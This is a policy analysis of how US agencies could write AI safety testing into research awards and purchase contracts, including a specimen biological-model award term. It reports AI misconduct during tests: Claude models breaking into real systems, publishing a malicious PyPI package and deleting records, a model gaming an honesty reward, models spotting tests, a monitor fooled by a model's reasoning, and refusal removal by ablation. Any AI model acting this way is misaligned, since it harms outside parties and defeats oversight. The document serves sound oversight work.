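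An entity of concern is a listed country, institution or person. The restriction covers any research in a listed country, and research by a listed institution or person anywhere else outside the United States. For computational work, the rule therefore depends on who does the research and where, not on what the model can do. With federal funding, an American university may train a model that designs viruses, but a partner may not train even a harmless protein model in a listed country.

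The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational research that could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent. It recommended weighing the benefits and risks before starting the research and planning how to share the results responsibly. This advice applied regardless of who funded the work. The 2026 policy replaces it with a White House-led group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

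There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A computer file can't infect anyone, and a rule on all biological models would mostly burden people who design medicines and enzymes. Laboratory work is also easier to regulate, because laboratories already have biosafety committees and inspectors. But once a team releases a model's parameters, a stranger with no federal grant may take the model's designs into a laboratory, and the policy won't cover that person.

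The remaining safeguard is then the company that makes the DNA. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Their request suggests that existing screening has gaps. An agency that funds biological models therefore has good reason to write its own award term rather than rely on the 2026 policy.

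### Five ways to define a covered model

An award term needs to define which models a given safety condition applies to, called the covered models. The life-science policies define covered experiments mainly by their likely results, whereas AI rules have mostly defined covered models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, because a developer can estimate it in advance.

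President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. These thresholds are easy to check and leave little room for dispute. However, they quickly become outdated because better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and they are of little use for judging specialised models.

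Biological training data is a more direct sign of risk. The Biden order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes. Training Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model the Arc Institute released in 2025, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 20 times the biological threshold but only a fiftieth of the general one.

The word "primarily" weakens the definition, because a developer could avoid it by mixing genomes with enough ordinary text. A funding condition that covers any model trained on the genomes of viruses that infect humans would be harder to avoid, but it would have missed Evo 2, whose developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. That was a sensible precaution, but someone who downloads the model can train it further on the missing data.

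Few developers take any precautions of this kind. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI found safeguards on about 3% of the more than 360 biological AI models it had reviewed. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 gave the same share for 375 tools, though that figure probably rests on the same data. Many of these models can't do anything dangerous and may not need safeguards. A 2025 index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is more worrying. It put 13 of 57 leading biological tools in its highest risk group, and eight of those 13 were fully open.

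An agency could also define a covered model by its measured capability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, set its "High" threshold in biology at meaningfully helping people with only basic training to create known threats. Capability is closest to what an agency cares about, but a developer that tests carelessly will find fewer dangerous abilities. Nobody can measure capability until the model exists, so a threshold can be used to decide whether a model is safe to release, but not whether an applicant should budget for testing.

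The condition could apply only to models that the public largely paid for, but the federal share of the cost is a poor test for safety requirements. NSF is contributing about 49% of the $152 million for Ai2's open models, so a rule that applied above half would miss that project. The share also depends on how the parties value donated equipment. NIH's approach, in which a grant of any size is enough, avoids disputes over the share. Defence purchasing rules do consider who paid when they assign rights to technical data, giving the government broader rights when it paid for all of the development than when a company paid for part.

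Finally, a condition could depend on whether the recipient plans to release the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour. A Commerce Department export rule of January 2025, which the department said in May 2025 it would rescind, required licences for the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights, because export law generally doesn't restrict published information. A safety condition should do the opposite and cover released weights, because a recipient can fix a model it keeps on its own servers but not the copies others have downloaded. Since plans can change, an award that covers only planned releases should also require notice before any unplanned one.

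### What $20 million of computing buys

Because federal awards are small, the choice of compute threshold largely determines which funded models are covered. Cloud companies have typically charged about $2 to $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training. The chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, and a well-run training job achieves about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴.

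At $2 an hour, $20 million buys 10 million chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, that gives about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventh of the 10²⁶ threshold. At $4 an hour, the same budget gives a fourteenth of the threshold. Reversing the calculation gives the cost of reaching each threshold.

| Threshold | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour |
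|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (Biden order, biological models) | 69,000 | $140,000 | $280,000 |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 6.9 million | $14 million | $28 million |
| 10²⁶ (Biden order and California) | 69 million | $140 million | $280 million |

These figures cover a single successful training run. Projects also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, so they can afford less training than the table suggests. Newer chips do more work per dollar, which increases the training a project can afford. Even so, Ai2 would only just reach 10²⁶ operations at the lower price if it spent its whole $152 million on one run. An agency that copied California's threshold into its grants would exempt practically every model those grants could pay to train.

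### Testing three definitions on the invented awards

The table applies three definitions to the four invented awards. The results for awards B and D assume that computing costs $2 an hour and that the whole award is spent on it.

| Invented award | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²³ operations, mainly on biological sequences | High score on a test of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
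| A: university interpretability grant | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the team trains a model |
| B: open-weight biological model | Misses it, at 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Covers it | Covers it only if a suitable test exists |
| C: military version of a frontier model | Covers it if the base model's training counts | Misses it | Probably covers it |
| D: open general-purpose model | Misses it, at 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Misses it | May cover it, but only after training |

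The general compute threshold does not cover either of the hypothetical awards that train a new model for public release. It covers hypothetical award C only if the drafter counts the original training as well as the military adaptation, because the adaptation alone may use only a tiny fraction of that compute. California's law adds the compute for a developer's later fine-tuning to the compute for the original model. A federal drafter could copy that rule without adopting the threshold.

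The biological threshold works well for invented award B but is useless for the others. A general-purpose model, such as the one in invented award D, may have been trained on thousands of virology papers and be able to explain laboratory methods, but genomes would make up almost none of its training data.

The capability test has the best coverage, but it comes late and depends on good evaluations. For hypothetical award B, a convincing evaluation might require making some of the model's designs in a laboratory, which could itself be dangerous gain-of-function research. The agency would have to rely on safer substitutes, such as asking the model to predict the effects of mutations that scientists have already studied.

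An agency would do better to use the project plan to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what happens next. For example, it could require testing for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1.4 million at the lower price, and for any model trained on the genomes of human viruses. These rules would cover invented awards B and D before the recipients spend much money, and invented award C through its base model. Some harmless models would also have to be tested, so the first round of tests should be cheap.

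None of these definitions covers invented award A, because its possible danger lies in a finding rather than a new model. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that many open-weight chat models largely stop refusing harmful requests if someone removes a single direction from their internal activity. The work helped explain how refusal works, but it also gave people a way to disable it with little computation. An outcome-based definition, like the ones in the life-science policies, could cover research likely to produce a new method of removing safeguards. It would also cover much useful safety research, so the agency should ask for notice before publication and reserve prior approval for exceptional cases.

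## Writing an evaluation requirement into a research award

Once an agency has decided which models a condition covers, it has to specify which tests the recipient must run, who checks them and what happens if the results are bad. Existing research awards contain very few terms it can copy.

### What grant notices ask for now

Bateyko and Levy's *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) is the broadest study of current practice. A NOFO, or notice of funding opportunity, is the document in which an agency advertises a grant. The two Cornell University researchers collected notices that agencies posted from 2009 to 2024 on Grants.gov, the government's main grants site. After excluding defence and intelligence agencies, they had 40,514 complete notices for competitive grants and cooperative agreements.

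They searched these for 13 terms taken from White House definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "model weight", and found 633 notices. After reading the relevant passages, they discarded notices that mentioned AI only in passing, for example in a standard appendix, and kept 407. Of these, 298 funded AI directly, through research, new tools, training courses or business partnerships. The other 109 suggested AI as a way to reach another goal, such as identifying cases of spina bifida.

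Only nine of the 407, about 2%, set review criteria or restrictions specific to AI. Most of the examples that Bateyko and Levy describe require applicants to disclose how they will use AI, or discourage or ban some use of it. The Library of Congress, for instance, barred recipients from using generative AI to produce teaching materials. None of the examples required a recipient to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The closest was a 2018 National Institute of Justice notice on tools against human trafficking, which required recipients to submit prototypes for outside auditing.

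The study has a large gap because its sample omits NSF and NIH, which publish their notices elsewhere. A condition can also first appear in the signed award. The number of AI conditions is therefore surely higher than nine, though nothing in the study suggests that testing requirements are common.

If an agency leaves a condition out of the notice, it may only be able to impose it on later grants. In 2023, reporters revealed that housing officials had used federal crime-prevention grants to buy cameras, then used facial recognition to track tenants and recordings to justify evictions. The Department of Housing and Urban Development found that the officials had broken no rules, so it could only ban automated surveillance in later grants.

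The Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to consider AI earlier in the grant process. It proposes that applicants disclose how they plan to use AI, with more detail for riskier uses, and that agencies borrow technical experts for their review panels. It also wants OMB to change its government-wide grant rules to require an AI risk assessment before each award, and agencies to monitor projects afterwards and stop funding the worst offenders.

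The federation's main concern is recipients who use AI badly, such as police forces with unreliable prediction software, so only part of the proposal applies to building models. The early risk assessment applies best, because the agency would learn that an applicant plans to train a covered model before the two agree on a budget. OMB can't add the assessment to the grant rules yet because Congress has blocked it until 11 December from finishing its rewrite of them, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). An individual agency can still put the assessment in its own notices.

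### NIH's terms for models trained on genetic data

NIH already restricts what researchers may do with generative models trained on detailed human genetic data. It keeps the data in controlled databases and approves each project that uses them. Because a model might reveal parts of its training data, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats the model and its parameters as derivatives of that data. Researchers can train such a model with NIH's approval, but they can share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They have to give it up when the project closes, unless they renew the project.

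Since January 2025, according to COGR, an association of research universities, NIH has also required people who want this data to attest in a signed statement that their institution's computers meet a demanding federal security standard called NIST SP 800-171.

NIH's terms are meant to protect privacy, but a safety condition could use the same structure. They cover the model's parameters, and the model stays private unless NIH agrees otherwise. The terms are fairly easy to apply because nobody has to interpret a test score, but they stop a team from publishing even a harmless model. NIH presented them as temporary. It asked for advice on safer sharing in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), and in December 2025 it proposed revising the underlying data policy. A testing requirement could replace this kind of blanket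 ban with a decision about each model.

### What to test

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model can help someone, for example, carry out a cyberattack or design a harmful virus. They address the agency's main worry most directly. A high score is more informative than a low one, because other users may get more out of the model than the testers did by using better prompts, extra tools or further training.

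Even a high score needs careful interpretation. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% of questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities. The model was clearly good at answering questions about fixing failed experiments, but the test didn't measure whether a beginner using it would succeed in a real laboratory.

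Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get harmful help from a model trained to refuse. They are worth paying for in invented award C, where the company will keep control of the model. They are much less useful for an open-weight chat model, because users can remove its refusals, as Arditi and colleagues showed.

A better way to test an open-weight model is to retrain it briefly and see which abilities return. In 2025 James Black and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses, which its developers had left out of its training data. The model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it hadn't seen, and did modestly better than chance at identifying coronavirus mutations that evade immunity. Testing only the released version would have missed these abilities.

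An agency might also test for unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a task or ignoring the user's limits. These tests are important for models that act on their own, which could include those in invented awards C and D. A model that only reads and writes DNA sequences can't do much of this, so the agency can leave these tests out of invented award B.

The last possible requirement is security for the model's weights, which calls for inspecting the recipient's computers more than testing the model. Delaying the release of the weights achieves nothing if someone steals them first. The NIH attestation already provides a precedent for this requirement. For open-weight models, the requirement can end on the day the weights are released.

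### When to test

Before training starts, when the plan is still easy to change, the agency can review the training data and ask the recipient to test a small pilot model. But a pilot may lack abilities that appear only in the full-sized version.

Testing during training can catch a problem while it's still easy to fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" when nobody had mentioned one, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company didn't detect a tendency to cheat until late in training.

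An award term can require the same practice of saving and testing copies of the model at set points during training. It should define those points by the share of planned computing used, because training schedules slip.

A test just before release gives the most reliable results because evaluators can examine the actual model that the public will download. But by then the team has spent most of its money and is eager to publish, so an agency that tests only at this stage will find it very hard to refuse the release. The agency should therefore set the release threshold before training.

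First-phase teams in the Department of Energy's (DOE) Genesis Mission receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). After about six months, DOE decides whether each team is eligible for a second phase worth roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years. This review is about scientific promise, but DOE could also ask for safety results then, before it commits the larger sum.

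DOE makes these awards as other transactions, even when a university leads the project, and can tie payments to milestones. That should make a testing term easier to negotiate than in an ordinary grant. Payment for testing should depend on the team finishing the test and reporting the results honestly. If it depended on a good score, the team would have a reason to make the test easy.

### Who runs the tests

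The recipient knows the model best and can test it every week without sending the weights anywhere. DOE's own model-building group, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, works partly this way. A DOE presentation (2026) lists model evaluation and safety and security among the consortium's teams. The obvious weakness of having recipients test their own models is that they want to publish.

CAISI has no stake in the release, and as a government body it can work with classified information that a university can't see. But the company models it already examines are general-purpose, and testing a DNA model requires different expertise. CAISI may also lack the staff to test models from many awards.

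An independent evaluator can bring the right specialists to each project. But a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. The agency should therefore choose the evaluator, or at least approve it, and receive the results at the same time as the developer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as another option. The proposal responds to Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which created a voluntary system for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. Participating developers give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them.

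Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody outside to catch errors. The research centres could check the work because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. The federation considers the extra time and resources this would take manageable.

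Research awards need a similar separation, because the official who picked a project also has some interest in its success. The best arrangement is probably for the recipient to run frequent, cheap tests and for an outside evaluator to repeat the few that decide whether the model can be released.

### What a bad result sets off

If the recipient only has to report a bad result, it has little reason to hide one, and the agency learns which problems are common. But the recipient can still publish the model the next day. A reporting requirement is enough for hypothetical award A, where the agency mainly needs notice of a risky finding.

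A mitigation plan sets out how the team will fix the problem. The team might remove some training data, release a smaller model, or let people use the model through a website without downloading it. DOE may offer a place to host that access, since its *The Genesis Mission* (2026) explains that successful models may become part of its American Science Cloud. Mitigation plans suit results that are worrying but uncertain, but a team and a friendly official can agree on a plan that changes very little.

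Only a hold on release keeps outsiders from getting the weights of a clearly dangerous model. However, the threat of a hold encourages the team to test less rigorously, and an agency that never decides could keep years of work from being released. The award should therefore set a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal it, in addition to the threshold for a hold and who decides. The Federation of American Scientists likewise recommends a dispute procedure for grantees facing enforcement.

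Setting the threshold is difficult because nobody knows exactly which score makes a biological model dangerous. The agency could compare the model with the best similar model that anyone can already download, since holding back a model that adds nothing would be pointless. But each new release raises the baseline, so a series of small steps could lead to a very capable model without triggering a hold. The agency would also need a fixed upper limit, even if it has to choose the number partly by judgement.

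### Who pays

If the award provides no money for the tests it requires, the team will probably choose the cheapest ones that satisfy the wording. A separate budget line avoids this and lets the agency see which tests it is paying for. For outside evaluation, the agency can set the money aside and pay the evaluator directly, which also makes the evaluator more independent of the team.

Companies can reasonably pay a share of testing costs. Under the Genesis Mission rules, DOE requires a company to cover at least 20% of the cost of its own research and development, which would presumably include testing. A company that will sell the resulting model could pay more.

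Invented award D provides only computing time, so the recipient could run tests but couldn't use the award to pay the people who design them. The agency would have to add a small cash grant or send its own evaluators.

### Tests that reached real systems

Tests can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't define which systems were off limits.

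In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

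The incidents were hard to find. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three cases in July. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in transcripts the first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. An agency that requires tests of dangerous abilities should therefore specify how to contain them in the same award term. Otherwise, it is paying inexperienced teams to run risky tests and relying on them to set the tests up correctly.

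The guidance in Anthropic's August 2026 post is a good starting point for drafting. It asks outside testers to take these precautions:

- run cyber tests in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape from the environment first, under close human supervision
- check that each exercise has a solution, because a model with an impossible task may look for one elsewhere
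- name the permitted targets and actions, and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as descriptions
- monitor the model continuously, and stop the run if it goes beyond the permitted scope

Isolation can fail. The same post notes that OpenAI's models had used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment. Monitoring can fail too. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the old transcripts, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. An award should require several of these protections.

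The duty should also bind whoever does the testing, including government bodies. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Other ways a testing term fails

Developers can be too generous when they grade their own models. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they thought the systems were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly, and it admitted that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. Anthropic published this correction itself and invited METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. A small team with a publication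 deadline might never have re-examined its first conclusion.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from automatic checks about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. An award could require the recipient to keep a record of dismissed warnings and show it to the outside evaluator.

Another problem is that models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of both. The best model classified them far better than chance, though not as well as people did. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will get a misleadingly good result.

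A model can also make the opposite mistake, as Mythos 5 did when it treated real systems as a simulation. When Anthropic rebuilt that exercise as an actual simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because that was true, the experiment can't establish what they would do to a real company.

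A good result on a behaviour test is fairly weak evidence of safety, and an award shouldn't treat it as permission to release a model. A bad result is stronger evidence of a problem, since it shows that the model will behave harmfully in at least some circumstances. The award could also require evaluators to report how often the model mentioned being tested.

Tests go out of date quickly. When researchers released a set of hacking challenges called Cybench in 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of them without help. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the challenges the company ran. A test that every strong model passes can no longer show which is more dangerous. If a three-year award names a specific test, that test may be useless before the model is finished.

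Even a new set of tests has gaps. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and its testing before release gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. The company has since added tests for this and expects other gaps remain. The award should therefore define the ability or behaviour that worries the agency and let the evaluator update the tests. The agency should pay for any expensive change, to be fair to the recipient.

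### A specimen term for invented award B

Suppose award B is worth $20 million and lasts three years. An agency could adapt the following term, which incorporates the choices above.

1. **Models covered.** This term covers the model funded by this award and any other model that the recipient trains on the genomes of viruses that infect humans, whoever pays for it.
2. **Test plan.** Before starting the main training run, the recipient must agree a test plan with the agency. The plan must state the tests, the public models used for comparison, and the scores that require a mitigation plan or a hold. The agency chooses the outside evaluator.
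3. **Tests by the recipient.** The recipient must test a pilot model, the main model after half the planned computing, and the finished model. The tests must measure how well the model predicts the known effects of mutations in human viruses. The recipient must repeat them after retraining a copy of the finished model on human-virus data, within a computing limit set in the plan.
4. **Outside evaluation.** The evaluator must repeat the tests on the finished model and may add others. It must send its results to the agency and the recipient on the same day.
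5. **Containment.** Testers must use isolated computers with no internet access and verify the isolation before each evaluation. Nobody may make the model's virus designs in a laboratory as part of these tests. Testers must delete retrained copies within 30 days of the agency's final decision. If a copy or a dangerous design leaves the test system, they must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours.
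6. **Release.** The recipient must keep the weights secure and may not release them until the agency decides in writing. The agency must decide within 30 days of receiving the evaluator's results. If it takes longer, it must pay the project's reasonable costs while the recipient waits. The recipient may appeal a hold to an official outside the funding programme.
7. **Changes.** The agency may update the tests before the evaluator begins work, but it must pay any added cost.
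8. **Partners.** The recipient must include this term in its agreement with any partner that trains, tests or stores a covered model.

Clause 5's rule on deleting copies follows NIH's terms for genetic data. It is needed because the retraining test, by design, produces a model that may be more dangerous than the one the team wants to publish. The ban on laboratory work means the tests can't show whether the model's designs would work.

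The timetable below leaves room for the main training run between months 10 and 20. The costs are rough illustrations and include staff and computing.

| Months | Work | Testing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Agree the test plan and build the isolated test system | $350,000 |
| 8–9 | Test the pilot model | $80,000 |
| 15 | Test the main model halfway through training | $80,000 |
| 21–22 | Test the finished model, including a retrained copy | $150,000 |
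| 23–25 | Outside evaluation | $400,000 |
| 26 | Agency decision | Paid by the agency |
| 27–36 | Reserve for retests after changes | $140,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,200,000** |

Testing takes 6% of the award, and the outside evaluation is the largest testing expense. Its budget would cover four specialists for three months at a full cost of $300,000 a year each, plus $100,000 for computing and other expenses. The retraining test could use 20,000 chip-hours, which cost $80,000 at $4 an hour, leaving $70,000 of that test's budget for staff. If the outside evaluation cost twice as much as expected, testing would still take only 8% of the award.

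The delay may bother the team more than the money does. It finishes training in month 20 and can't release the weights until at least month 26, by which time a rival may have published something better. The agency could shorten the wait by having the evaluator prepare its tests during training. The team can use the model for its own research in the meantime.

The same $1.2 million would be only 0.6% of invented award C but twice the entire value of invented award A. Much of the cost of testing is fixed, so an agency can't simply require every recipient to spend 6%. For award A, 6% is $36,000, which might pay for an outside expert to read a risky paper before publication but not for a serious evaluation of a new model.

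## Writing safety terms into a federal purchase contract

The government's rules for buying AI are much more developed than its rules for AI grants. Since October 2026, GSA has had a standard clause for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind most chatbots. The clause gives the government some useful rights over the safety of what it buys, but it barely addresses how companies build their models.

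### How a clause gets into a contract

A contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, can negotiate a safety term into a single contract, but getting the same term into every contract takes longer. When OMB issues a requirement, contracting officers at first write it into their solicitations in their own words.

The government needs an acquisition regulation to make the wording uniform across contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation covers most federal purchasing, and agencies add their own supplements, such as the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR). To make a change that significantly affects contractors, an agency normally has to publish a proposal in the Federal Register, take public comments and then publish a final rule. This rulemaking often takes more than a year.

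A class deviation is faster because the agency can depart from its regulation for a whole class of contracts and leave the formal rulemaking for later. GSA is rewriting its entire regulation this way under memo RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). Contracting staff can use each new part at once and must start using it by a listed date. The new text stays in force until GSA rescinds it or moves it into the regulation. GSA doesn't plan to publish marked-up comparisons of the old and new text, and Koses encourages readers to find the differences with AI tools.

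Agencies can also use deviations to remove a clause quickly. The Department of Commerce (2025) issued a deviation, effective January 2026, telling its contracting officers to stop using a whistleblower clause tied to the 2009 economic stimulus. The next administration could just as easily drop a safety clause that an agency had added by deviation.

GSA is limited in what it can add. Under the memo, a deviation may include new language to match the government-wide overhaul of purchasing rules, or because an executive order or OMB memorandum requires it. GSA could cite both reasons for its AI clause. To require companies to test models for dangerous abilities before selling them, it would probably need a new order or memorandum. GSA's regulation also can't require a contractor to sign a certification unless federal law allows it, so a clause that relied on signed safety statements would need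 careful drafting.

A contracting officer may add the new language to a contract already in force "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the company something of value in return. For its main purchasing schedule, GSA instead uses a periodic "refresh" that changes thousands of standing contracts at once.

### The OMB memoranda

OMB has changed its instructions on buying AI several times. The Biden administration's acquisition memo, M-24-18 of September 2024, built on M-24-10, an earlier memo about how agencies use AI. Both focused on AI that could affect people's rights or safety. For such systems, M-24-18 required contracts to make vendors report serious incidents and malfunctions, normally within 72 hours. M-24-10 encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require the results of safety testing, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

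M-24-18 applied to solicitations from 23 March 2025. The Trump administration replaced both memos on 3 April, so hardly any contracts can have used the acquisition terms.

One of the replacements, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must also assess the AI's likely impact, monitor it and keep people in charge of it, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using their high-impact systems.

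This requirement makes the agency test the model for a particular use. If a veterans' hospital wants a model to rank patients by urgency, it must check that the model ranks them well. Nobody has to check whether the same model could help someone design a virus, because the hospital isn't using it for that.

The other replacement, M-25-22, covers purchasing, and its terms mostly protect the government as a customer. For example, vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and agencies must avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. If the planned use is high-impact, the contract must also help the agency meet the testing and monitoring requirements of M-25-21. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* identifies M-25-22 as the basis for GSA's clause.

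### What M-26-04 makes vendors disclose

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is OMB's most recent memo on buying AI. The memo, M-26-04, carries out the July 2025 executive order on truthful and ideologically neutral models. OMB's director issued it on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo covers every LLM an agency buys, except for national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence, but they should still check those models before using them.

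Agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary document that often covers training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that break the order's principles

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. OMB's optional list includes the vendor's behind-the-scenes instructions to the model, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. It also includes red teaming for biased output and the results of evaluations that measure bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. OMB wants any additional request to focus on the order's principles, which don't mention cyberattacks or biological weapons.

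A footnote allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when they compare competing offers, provided that the solicitation lists the relevant factors. An agency could therefore announce that it will give credit for thorough testing for dangerous abilities and then compare the vendors' system cards. Vendors would not be required to run these tests, but those that had run none would find it harder to win the contract.

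OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that compel vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This is sensible for most purchases because each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. The advice would hinder a safety evaluation only if the evaluators needed to retrain the model or examine its internal workings, and they could do that on the vendor's computers.

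The memo also recommends that agencies label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The label supports ending a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and it can matter in a fraud case.

Agencies had to put the requirements into new solicitations immediately and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. They should also add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before any extension. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The terms of a three-year contract signed in 2026 would still bind the vendor after that date.

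### GSA's clause in three versions

GSA published a draft of its AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful uses" peaked. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the draft had already circulated in January. Ramish and Colson (2026), in *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns*, describe the clause as the first in acquisition regulation to be written specifically for AI systems.

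The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but didn't require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. These terms are hard to reconcile, because a model's refusals of harmful requests come partly from its training and partly from filters and instructions the vendor adds. A vendor could switch off the filters, but without retraining, the model would still refuse some requests.

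The same GSA draft required vendors to tell the government within seven days of finding that a change had weakened a model's safety guardrails, even though it forbade vendors to enforce many of those guardrails. However, the agency buying the model could agree different licence terms with the vendor when it placed an order.

GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that it removed the broad licence and the ban on refusals. The government could use the model only for the purposes in the contract. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft also let vendors keep their source code, weights and trade secrets private. If the government found that a model broke the neutrality principles, it had to give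 the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before charging the vendor any termination costs.

GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a class deviation. Contracting officers could use it at once and had to use it from 19 October, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA scheduled a refresh for 6 November to add the clause to the purchasing schedule, and formal rulemaking will follow. The table shows how the main terms changed.

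| Term | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The vendor supplies AI or uses it to do the contract work | An LLM processes government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use | The government is buying an LLM or a product in which one is a material feature |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the neutrality principles | Vendor must "ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
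| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Vendor must use American models as much as possible | Limits on foreign control, with exceptions for some open models |
| Suppliers | Vendor answers for every AI provider it relies on | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost of removing a failed system | No cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

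All three versions let the government run its own automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. In the March draft, the vendor had to provide tools for running the tests on the live system, and the government could keep its questions secret. The questions also counted as government data, which vendors could not use for training. Keeping the questions secret and out of training is good test design, because a model trained on them can score well without being any safer.

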